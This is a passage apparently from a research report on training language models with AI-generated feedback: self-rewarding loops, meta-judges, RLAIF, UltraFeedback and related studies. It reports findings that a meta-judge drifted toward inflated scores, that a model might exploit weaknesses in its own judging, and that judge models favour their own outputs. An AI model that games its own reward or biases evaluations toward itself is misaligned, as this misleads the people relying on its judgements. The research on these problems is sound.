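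Training M1 on 3,964 pairs of its own winning and losing answers produced M2, and training M2 on 6,942 of its own pairs produced M3. The losing answers were essential. When the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the fine-tuning data, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

### What improved

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score | Agreement with humans | Average answer length |
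|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | – | 6.85 | 65.1% | – |
| M1 | 9.94% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| M2 | 15.38% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.44% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M3's win rate was 20.44%, higher than that of Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), but slightly lower than that of the March version (22.07%). In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. Between M1 and M3, the largest gains on MT-Bench were in role-play and in extracting information from text. Scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.93 for the SFT baseline to 4.17 for M3.

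Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers, so these win rates don't measure how much the writing improved. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also checked the results by hand. They compared each model's answers with the SFT baseline's on 50 prompts, with three of them judging each pair blind, and the later models had the larger advantage. But people like long answers too, 50 prompts is a small sample, and the judges had designed the method.

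*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provided better evidence six months later by rerunning the self-rewarding loop on the smaller Llama 3 8B and controlling for length. The researchers chose the shortest of several similarly high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of several similarly low-scoring answers as the loser. Over four rounds, the average answer grew only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. GPT-4 was still the evaluator, but length can't explain most of that gain.

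Between M1 and M3, the loop lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of hard science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues point out that their prompts had little to do with such tests. They did not evaluate the models' safety.

### How much of it was self-made?

Agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 percentage points from the SFT baseline to M3. The first 13.6 points came when the researchers added the 1,630 judging examples to the training data, before the model had learned anything from its own scores. A model wrote those examples, but the researchers used human rankings to choose which ones to keep. Two rounds of self-rewarding added the other 3.0 points.

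The 3-point rise is hard to tell from noise. The test has about 190 prompts, with an average of just under three ranked answers each. That gives roughly 500 pairs and a standard error of nearly two points on each percentage. Most of the other measures of judging also rose, so a small improvement is plausible. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge.

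Without the judging examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give tended to converge on 4. Few prompts therefore produced both a winning and a losing answer, and the two rounds yielded 541 and 429 pairs. The resulting models still improved on the SFT baseline but performed far worse than M2 and M3.

The experiment also used two other models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Its role was limited, because it wrote none of the answers and gave none of the scores, and in a check on 30 cases M1, M2 and M3 could all write usable prompts themselves. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the model's latest answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous ones, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop. If a model starts to exploit weaknesses in its own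 judging, an outside judge may detect this in time to end the round before much harm is done. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a self-rewarding model without an outside check.

### Similar loops from the same winter

The training loop came from a December 2023 paper by another Meta team, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a model write four answers to each prompt, paired the best with the worst, and trained the model again on the new pairs. Three of the four researchers also worked on self-rewarding. Xu and colleagues picked the best and worst answers with a fixed reward model trained on human preferences, whereas a self-rewarding model judges its own answers. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, one round of DPO gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of 50.2%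 against an older OpenAI model, and a second round raised it to 53.6% with the same reward model.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Los Angeles, describes SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method that uses no judge. SPIN always ranks the answer already in the fine-tuning dataset above the model's own answer. Its loss has the same form as DPO's. In one example, the prompt asks how people commute in Southampton. The dataset's answer notes a lack of current data and mentions buses, while the model's answer gives invented, precise percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of training, the model's answer no longer included percentages.

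Like self-rewarding, SPIN runs in repeated rounds and uses the model's own latest answers, but it does not judge their quality. Once the model writes just like the dataset, it has nothing left to learn. On six standard tests, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose by 2.7 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues in this experiment's dataset, so the model was learning to imitate a stronger one.

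*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came from Google DeepMind in February. At every training step, the current policy writes two answers, a separate judge model picks one, and a DPO update follows immediately, whereas Yuan and colleagues refreshed their labels only twice, after thousands of pairs. Human raters preferred the online method 58% of the time over alternatives that included RLHF and RLAIF. Guo and colleagues also tried the same online updates with RLAIF's fixed reward model choosing the winners. The resulting policy won no more than about 30% of comparisons with the one trained directly on the judge model's choices, which supports the view that reward models become unreliable as the policy's writing changes.

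| Method | Who picks the winner | Does the judge improve during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A reward model trained on human preferences | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No one: the dataset's answer always wins | No judge |
| Guo and colleagues | A separate judge model | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | That is the aim |

Guo and colleagues noted that the policy could label its own answers, as Yuan and colleagues had done, but that the judge could then be no larger than the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 XS as both policy and judge, the online method beat ordinary DPO, which used labels collected in advance, in only 36% of comparisons evaluated by Google's Gemini Pro. With the large PaLM 2 L as judge, it won 82%. The small judge was still useful, as human raters gave the policy trained on its labels 3.41 out of 5 for quality, compared with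 3.38 for a policy trained by RLHF.

The online method has since developed separately. He, Zhao and colleagues (*Direct Advantage Regression*, 2025) had the judge score each answer instead of choosing between two, and found that its scores agreed with people more consistently than its choices did. Their method outperformed the original online feedback in evaluations by GPT-4 Turbo. The scores in the self-rewarding loop have a similar advantage in principle, but DPO then reduces them to a preferred answer and a rejected one.

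### When the judge stops improving

Yuan and colleagues said self-rewarding could create "a kind of virtuous circle", in which better judging leads to better answers and then to better judging. They expected the improvement to level off eventually, but had run only two rounds of self-labelling on one model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggested that this loop trains the model to answer well but hardly trains it to judge, so it added a third role. Besides answering and judging, the model acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and decides which follows the scoring rules more accurately. The two judgements form a preference pair, which DPO uses to train the model to judge more like the better one.

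In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared that answer's 11 judgements two at a time, in both orders, and the researchers converted the wins into Elo scores to find the best and worst judgements. To test the judge, they measured how often its ranking matched GPT-4's on 170 fixed pairs of answers.

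| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, with meta-judge | Judge matches GPT-4, self-rewarding | Judge matches GPT-4, with meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% |

Under plain self-rewarding, the answers improved by ten points while the judge showed no trend. With 170 pairs, the standard error is almost four points, so a small improvement in the judge could have gone undetected, but there was no steady rise of the kind needed for answers and judging to keep improving each other. The policy can therefore make progress for a few rounds without an improving judge, because even a mediocre judge can tell the best of seven answers from the worst often enough to be useful. By the fourth round, self-rewarding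 was adding only 0.6 points.

The meta-judge raised the final win rate, but its effect on judging is less clear because its lead on the 170 pairs is about the size of the error. Agreement with human rankings rose at first and then slipped. This version also relied on human rankings, which Yuan and colleagues had used to filter the judging examples it started with.

The meta-judge became more biased towards high scores during training. Before training, when two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time. After one round, it did so 98% of the time. This trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, the judge could no longer separate good answers from better ones. It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions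 called for whole points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used the last two to improve answers alone.

In January 2026 the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) still described most self-rewarding methods as improving the answers and not the judge.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more basic problem. A model trained by DPO can be used to rank answers either by prompting it as a judge or by calculating the implied reward from the DPO formula, which depends on how much more likely an answer has become since training began. If the model has learned what its judge prefers, the two rankings should usually agree. In a self-rewarding version of Mistral 7B, they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in all three rounds, about the rate expected by chance.

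The disagreement was just as common on pairs the model had already trained on. On those pairs, the implied reward usually reproduces the labels from the previous round, so the updated judge's rankings contradicted the earlier labels about half the time. Either the new judge is better and the earlier labels were poor, or the judge is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement and ran DPO only on pairs where both rankings had the same winner. They report a 14% improvement in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Agreement is a sensible filter, but it can't catch mistakes that both rankings share, and these may well be common when a model judges its own answers.

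Yuan and colleagues saw little or no gain in mathematics and concluded that the loop mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A single score out of 5 is also poorly suited to a long calculation, where one wrong line can spoil an otherwise excellent answer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of the finished answer.

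### A theory of a different reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer what they call the first rigorous guarantees for self-rewarding models. But the reward in their mathematics is not a judge's score. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer:

r(y) = log π(y)

The model gives higher rewards to answers it was already more likely to write, without rereading them or applying a scoring rule.

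In the theory, a model's hesitancy is 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer, averaged over prompts. If that probability is always 1 in 1,000, the hesitancy is 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that one round of training can fail badly when the hesitancy is comparable to the number of training pairs. Over several rounds, the effect of the initial hesitancy fades exponentially. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs per round, so four times as many pairs halve it.

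An "error" here means that the final model lacks confidence in its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 60% probability of being the capital of Australia and Canberra 40%. If the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model have equal weight, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Sydney's probability rises from 60% to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Training is succeeding by the theory's measure, even though the answer is wrong. A judge prompted to check the answer might have recognised the mistake.

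This reward is closer to the majority vote that Google used on PaLM's mathematics answers in 2022 than to the scores of M1 and M2. It can help when a model's most common answer is usually correct, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which such rewards worked well on reasoning tasks. They also argue that their result matches the early gains and later plateau in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. But M2 gained 5.4 points on AlpacaEval and M3 another 5.1, so the gains had barely slowed. The four-round rerun on Llama 3 did level off, but scores clustering near the maximum would explain that equally well. The theory does not establish whether a model that learns from its own judgements will keep improving.

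Some recent work uses a model's unaided judgement as a baseline to improve on. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research experiments and supplies the rewards for them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives written feedback to improve that scoring. The weak baseline is training on Haiku's unguided scores, and the upper limit is training on Opus's scores throughout.

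## Did the idea have to wait for capable judge models?

Experiments with weaker judges suggest that a model didn't have to judge answers very well before its labels were worth training on. That counts against one explanation for so many similar papers in so short a time, which is that training on a model's verdicts became obvious to any competent laboratory once models could judge well. If that were the reason, earlier models should have been too poor as judges to be useful. The timing does fit the explanation, because work on AI labels spread in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

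### Anthropic's test of its own judges

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's models could tell a better reply from a worse one. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers had written 221 conversations, each ending in two model replies, and ranked each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By December 2022 models could pick the better reply in well over 90% of the pairs, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms. Some of these counted a harmless and helpful reply as better than an evasive one.

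Bai and colleagues tested two kinds of judge on the combined 438 comparisons. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels scored each reply, and were counted as correct when they gave the better reply the higher score. Language models, either pretrained only or tuned to be helpful, chose between the replies as a multiple-choice question. Their accuracy rose with size, and chain of thought raised it considerably further for the larger models. Averaging the verdicts from five chains added a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the language models were still less accurate than the reward models, but Bai and colleagues projected from the trend that larger ones would rival them.

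The test probably favoured the language models a little, because reward models trained on the crowdworkers' choices would score lower on the harder questions where evasion counted as a mistake. With 438 comparisons, each accuracy figure also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the projection was only a rough guide.

Google's 2023 results provide a rough test of the forecast. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 72.1% of harmlessness pairs and 69.1% of helpfulness pairs. A much smaller reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences 72.1% of the time for harmlessness and 76.0% for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues measured the judge and the reward models on different pairs, so small gaps mean little. Still, the forecast seems to have come true for harmlessness, where Anthropic had used AI labels, but not for helpfulness,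 where it had kept human labels.

### How poor can a judge be?

Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 label the same pairs of summaries. PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, PaLM 2 S 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. Guessing would give 50%. They then trained a policy on labels from PaLM 2 XS, a model no bigger than the policy, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

| | Labels from PaLM 2 L | Labels from PaLM 2 XS |
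|---|---|---|
| Labels agree with humans | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Reward model agrees with humans | 74.2% | 66.4% |
| Policy beats SFT baseline | 71% | 68% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 59% |

The gap was 15 points between the judges, 8 between the reward models, and 3 between the policies. Correcting for length eliminated the 3-point gap.

Part of the explanation is that random labelling mistakes shrink the score gaps between answers without reversing them, and more labels make up for the weaker signal. Suppose 73% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, which means a score gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a judge gets a random 30% of labels backwards, A wins 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 59% of the time. The best-fitting gap falls to 0.37, but A still comes out ahead. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share that the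 judge gets right. By that rule, five labels from PaLM 2 XS are about as useful as one from PaLM 2 L, and the 92,000 labels from PaLM 2 XS were about as useful as 19,000 from PaLM 2 L. That was evidently plenty to teach a small model to summarise Reddit posts.

The reward models' scores fit this account. The one trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels matched human preferences more often than the labels themselves did, as expected if training averages out random errors. The two figures come from different pairs, but Google tested the judges only on easy pairs, so the comparison is unlikely to overstate the reward model's advantage.

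PaLM 2 XS's mistakes were also less harmful than its agreement figure suggests. That figure rounds every soft label to a single winner, so a wrong label of 0.51 counts as much as a wrong label of 0.99. The model showed position bias on 56% of pairs, but averaging the two orders would have turned many of those labels into harmless near-ties. If the labels on those pairs were no better than coin flips, PaLM 2 XS must have been right about 79% of the time on the rest, compared with 84% for PaLM 2 L by the same calculation. The small model showed position bias far more often, but was nearly as reliable as the large one on pairs where it didn't.

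Weak judges don't always suffice. Collecting more labels doesn't remove a bias that the labels share. Kwon and colleagues' negotiating agents did far worse when GPT-2 judged them than when GPT-3 did. PaLM 2 XS was also a 2023 model tuned to follow instructions, so its success doesn't prove that a 2020 model of the same size would have done as well.

### Asking the question well

A model's accuracy as a judge depends partly on how it is asked to judge. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 65% of the time after length correction, compared with 59% for a policy trained on preference labels from either PaLM 2 XS or PaLM 2 L. With PaLM 2 L, the best and worst prompts for comparing summaries differed in accuracy by 8.2 points, about twice the difference between PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 S. The worst prompt contained eight worked examples. The choice of examples probably didn't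 cause its low accuracy, because when Lee and colleagues tried ten random examples, one at a time, in the basic prompt, none did better than using no example.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in mathematics. They had GPT-4 grade answers to ten questions, with the answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong one. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. The answers misled it even on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6, but it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. The best method, which left 3 failures, was to have GPT-4 solve the question without seeing the answers, then put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

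Some of the apparent improvement in models as judges came from better prompting. GPT-4 already had the necessary knowledge, but the researchers had to find a prompt that brought it out. Anthropic had done something similar in July 2022 when it settled on lettered options.

### After ChatGPT

Researchers were using language models to label text before ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang, Liu and others, *Want to reduce labeling cost? GPT-3 can help*. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) first appeared in the same month as Constitutional AI. In tests reported in a later version, ChatGPT did about as well as GPT-3 on SST2, a standard test of sentiment classification, so its advantage for simple labelling was its lower price.

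*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, March 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same written instructions. One task was to decide whether a tweet was about content moderation. Measured against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowdworkers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the human price. ChatGPT gave the same label in two separate runs at least 91% of the time, while two research assistants agreed 79% of the time, but a model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two people working independently. The labels also recorded only what a text was about, which is easier to judge than which of two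 answers is better.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4's preferences matched people's. They wrote 80 two-part questions, which became the MT-Bench benchmark, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these judges 85% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the 85% partly reflects uneven matchups, such as GPT-4 against a LLaMA model with no chat training.

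They also checked about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. The user and the judge both picked a winner in 63% of cases with GPT-4, but in only about half with Claude and GPT-3.5. In those cases, GPT-4 agreed with the user 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. As with Google's judges, the stronger model's main advantage was reaching a steady verdict more often.

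In May 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues had already moved from measuring AI models' verdicts to training on them in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted to give academics a cheap way to test RLHF methods before paying for human labels. Their 13 simulated raters, made from several OpenAI models and prompts, agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human. The researchers ranked eleven models and training methods once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order.

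The simulated labels were less good for training a model that people would use. Crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Simulated raters, with a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |

Dubois and colleagues reversed those labels to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. By the rule of thumb above, the reversals made 10,000 labels about as useful as 2,500 unreversed ones, which may have been too few. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the human labels varied almost as much and produced the best policy. The human labels also had an advantage, because they came from the same kind of people who judged the result.

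In October, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) released a far larger set of AI labels in *UltraFeedback*. They gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, explaining its scores. In a check on 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three students 68.6% of the time. Students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human preferences in four public datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human labels raised this to 71.0%.

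The same month, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face used the scores to train a chat model (*Zephyr*, 2023). For each prompt, they paired the top-scoring answer with one of the other three at random, then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the pairs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B at 6.86, which was ten times as large and was trained on many human labels. GPT-4 both supplied Zephyr's labels and graded the test, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 gives higher scores to models trained on its own output. In a shorter run, training on preference pairs raised the score from 6.64 to 7.00, while training the model to imitate only the top answers lowered it to 6.19.

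| Work, 2023 | What the model's verdicts were for | Cites Constitutional AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues, March | Classifying text | No |
| Dubois and colleagues, May | Simulating raters for training and testing | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues, June | Evaluating chat models | No |
| Cui and colleagues, October | A public training set | Yes |
| Tunstall and colleagues, October | Training a chat model | No |

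The judges of 2023 are long out of date. In *GuessArena* (2025), a guessing game that tests models' specialist knowledge, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 92.3% of 1,200 cases, and the other judges all exceeded 86%. The choice of judge made little difference there, but the task is narrow. JudgeBench, still in use in 2026, is designed to be harder. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), it has 620 pairs of closely matched answers, each with a reliable correct verdict, so a judge can't succeed by favouring the longer or tidier answer. A three-stage prompt in *RTLC -- Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique* (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on this test without further training. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that good results from the strongest judges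 may not carry over to small models that people run on their own computers.

### What else was missing?

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3, which dates from 2020, to judge their games, and Anthropic's judge was usually only a pretrained model. If judging ability had been the only obstacle, researchers could probably have trained on model judgments a year or more earlier, at least for simple tasks.

Access to a strong model explains much of the timing outside the big laboratories. Gilardi, Dubois, Cui and their colleagues all got their labels from OpenAI's models, and Zephyr reused Cui's labels. Dubois and colleagues say their method assumes a judge much more powerful than the model being trained. A university training a 7-billion-parameter model can meet that assumption, but a company building the best model in the world has no stronger judge to use. Access can't explain the timing at Anthropic,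 OpenAI or Google, which had strong models of their own in 2022.

Reinforcement learning was another barrier, although OpenAI and DeepMind had working systems before Constitutional AI appeared. Bai and colleagues credit six people with building or leading Anthropic's reinforcement learning system, and say the rewriting stage of their method is easier for others to adopt because it doesn't need one. Dubois and colleagues listed the lack of tested public code among the main obstacles to research, along with the cost of labels and the lack of reliable evaluation. They released their own code, and most of their training runs took under two hours on one machine with eight processors. DPO then made reinforcement learning optional, and Zephyr's training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 processors.

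The remaining possible explanation is the published example of Constitutional AI. Gilardi et al. and Zheng et al. used models in place of human raters without citing it, so that general idea evidently didn't depend on it. But neither group trained a chat model on the models' judgments. Dubois et al., Cui et al. and Lee et al. all did, and all cite Constitutional AI. Tunstall et al. cite only Anthropic's earlier work on human feedback, but they took their labels from Cui et al., who present their dataset as an extension of Anthropic's and Google's approach.

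The work published in 2023 can't show how much Constitutional AI's example mattered, because the other obstacles disappeared at almost the same time. ChatGPT came out a few weeks before Constitutional AI, GPT-4 three months after it, and DPO in May 2023. The evidence from 2022 is more informative, because OpenAI and DeepMind both had capable models and working RLHF that year, yet only Anthropic published a chat model trained on preference labels from a prompted judge. With the possible exception of OpenAI's undated work on GPT-4, having a good enough judge was not enough to make a laboratory use it this way.

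## How far have AI labels replaced human ones?

Every laboratory that trained on AI labels still relied on people. AI replaced them only in choosing between answers or scoring them during training. People still wrote the standard for those judgments and supplied much of the material that training started from. In three of the four best-known cases, they also judged the finished model.

### The human input that remained

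| Human input | Constitutional AI | GPT-4 | Google's RLAIF | Self-rewarding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging | Two lists of 16 principles, plus worked examples | An 18-option rubric for refusals | Labelling instructions, based on OpenAI's for summaries | A five-point scoring prompt |
| Prompts | 177,792 from people, about 1.1 million from a model | Undisclosed, with some training data from outside experts | Reddit posts and crowdworkers' conversations | New prompts from Llama 2-Chat |
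| Starting material | A helpful model trained on human labels | Undisclosed | Models already fine-tuned on examples | 3,200 human answers, and 1,630 judging examples filtered by human rankings |
| Human preference labels | 135,296 for helpfulness, none for harmlessness | The main source of rankings, number undisclosed | None for training, but used to compare labelling prompts | None in the training pairs |
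| Final evaluation | Crowdworkers, 18,409 comparisons | Human labellers, 5,214 prompts | Human raters, three per set of answers | Mostly GPT-4, with the researchers checking 50 prompts |

Bai and colleagues could have mixed human and AI labels for harmlessness, but they left the human ones out to show that the method worked without them. The "none" in the table is therefore not evidence that human labels would have added nothing.

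AI labeling greatly increased the number of labels that depend on one human decision. A crowdworker's choice labels one pair, whereas Constitutional AI used 16 principles to produce 182,831 labels, or about 11,400 per principle. A careless phrase in a principle can therefore skew thousands of labels in the same direction, many more than the few a careless rater would spoil.

OpenAI replaced the least human labelling. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, human labellers even made the main comparison with the previous model, GPT-3.5. They saw both models' answers in random order, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts. Yuan and colleagues replaced the most, since a model wrote the new prompts, the policy judged its own answers, and GPT-4 did most of the grading.

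This report is therefore about the origins of a narrow discovery, that a written instruction and a capable model can replace many thousands of individual human preference labels. Later researchers asked whether the labels were what improved the models, and whether a model can label fairly.

### The labels or the example answers?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of open chat models often took example answers for supervised fine-tuning from GPT-3.5, but preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement after preference training might therefore come only from introducing a stronger model at that stage.

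To test this, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 answer the same prompts. They then trained several pretrained models in four ways. When they included preference training, they used 90% of the prompts for it, because fine-tuning on more than the first 10% had brought little improvement. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

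| Example answers | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Win rate up by more than 10 points for most models |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 labels, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

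The pattern was similar when Claude wrote both the answers and the labels. A strong model's labels added almost nothing once the same model had written the example answers.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why. It ranked 100 possible answers by quality, with the strong model's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. They trained one policy to imitate the strong model and another on perfectly accurate labels for pairs of the student's own answers. The imitator did better, because labels can only favour the best of the answers the student already writes, which may not include any as good as the strong model's.

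The gains also depended on which model was being trained. Llama 7B improved much less than Mistral 7B, so the researchers swapped the two models' preference pairs. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's pairs. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's pairs. The choice of pairs therefore mattered little compared with the choice of model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

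This is a serious objection to crediting the labels for the success of small open models such as Zephyr, but it is weaker when there is no stronger model to imitate. Lee and colleagues improved a model with scores from an identical copy of itself. In the self-rewarding loop, a model improved when trained on its own preference pairs but not when trained to imitate its own best answers.

Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human labels. People usually find it easier to compare two good answers than to write one. For a model, comparing can take more compute than writing, because it has to process the prompt and both answers. Having a strong model compare answers, as human raters do, may therefore waste some of what it can offer.

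### Judges that favour their own text

A judge model might also prefer answers it wrote itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked it which was better. In a separate prompt, they asked it which summary it had written.

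Each model favoured its own work. In every pair of models, the scores the two gave their own summaries against the other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one must have overrated its own. For example, if GPT-4 gave its summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the total would be 130%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy when it could compare two, but when shown one summary at a time, it nearly always answered that it had not written it. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

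Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition caused the favouritism, but a correlation can't prove it. They also labelled each summary with its author's name, then swapped the names. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. On the other, the swap had no clear effect, and Llama 2 showed none on either dataset.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its own answer anyway, particularly on mathematics and exam questions.

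Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller reply in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Suppose a model judging exam answers must choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one. It may pick its own out of favouritism, or because it still doesn't know the answer. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favoured its own wrong answer than the other model's.

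On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B assigned its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being better than the correct ones, 0.3 points more than it assigned to other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B assigned its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance, 23.3 points more than it assigned to those of other models. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

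The effect disappeared on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior ones. This result calls for some caution because GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, and a judge from the same company may share GPT-4's preferences. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that labels from models can be biased and recommend repeating the test with human labels.

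Self-preference also matters less for training than for evaluation. In Constitutional AI and the self-rewarding loop, a single model wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge couldn't favour one because of which model wrote it. Google's judge had written none of the answers it labelled, which came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's datasets. Self-preference can decide the winner when a judge compares its own answers with another model's, as in UltraFeedback or on a leaderboard.

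### Judges and their students

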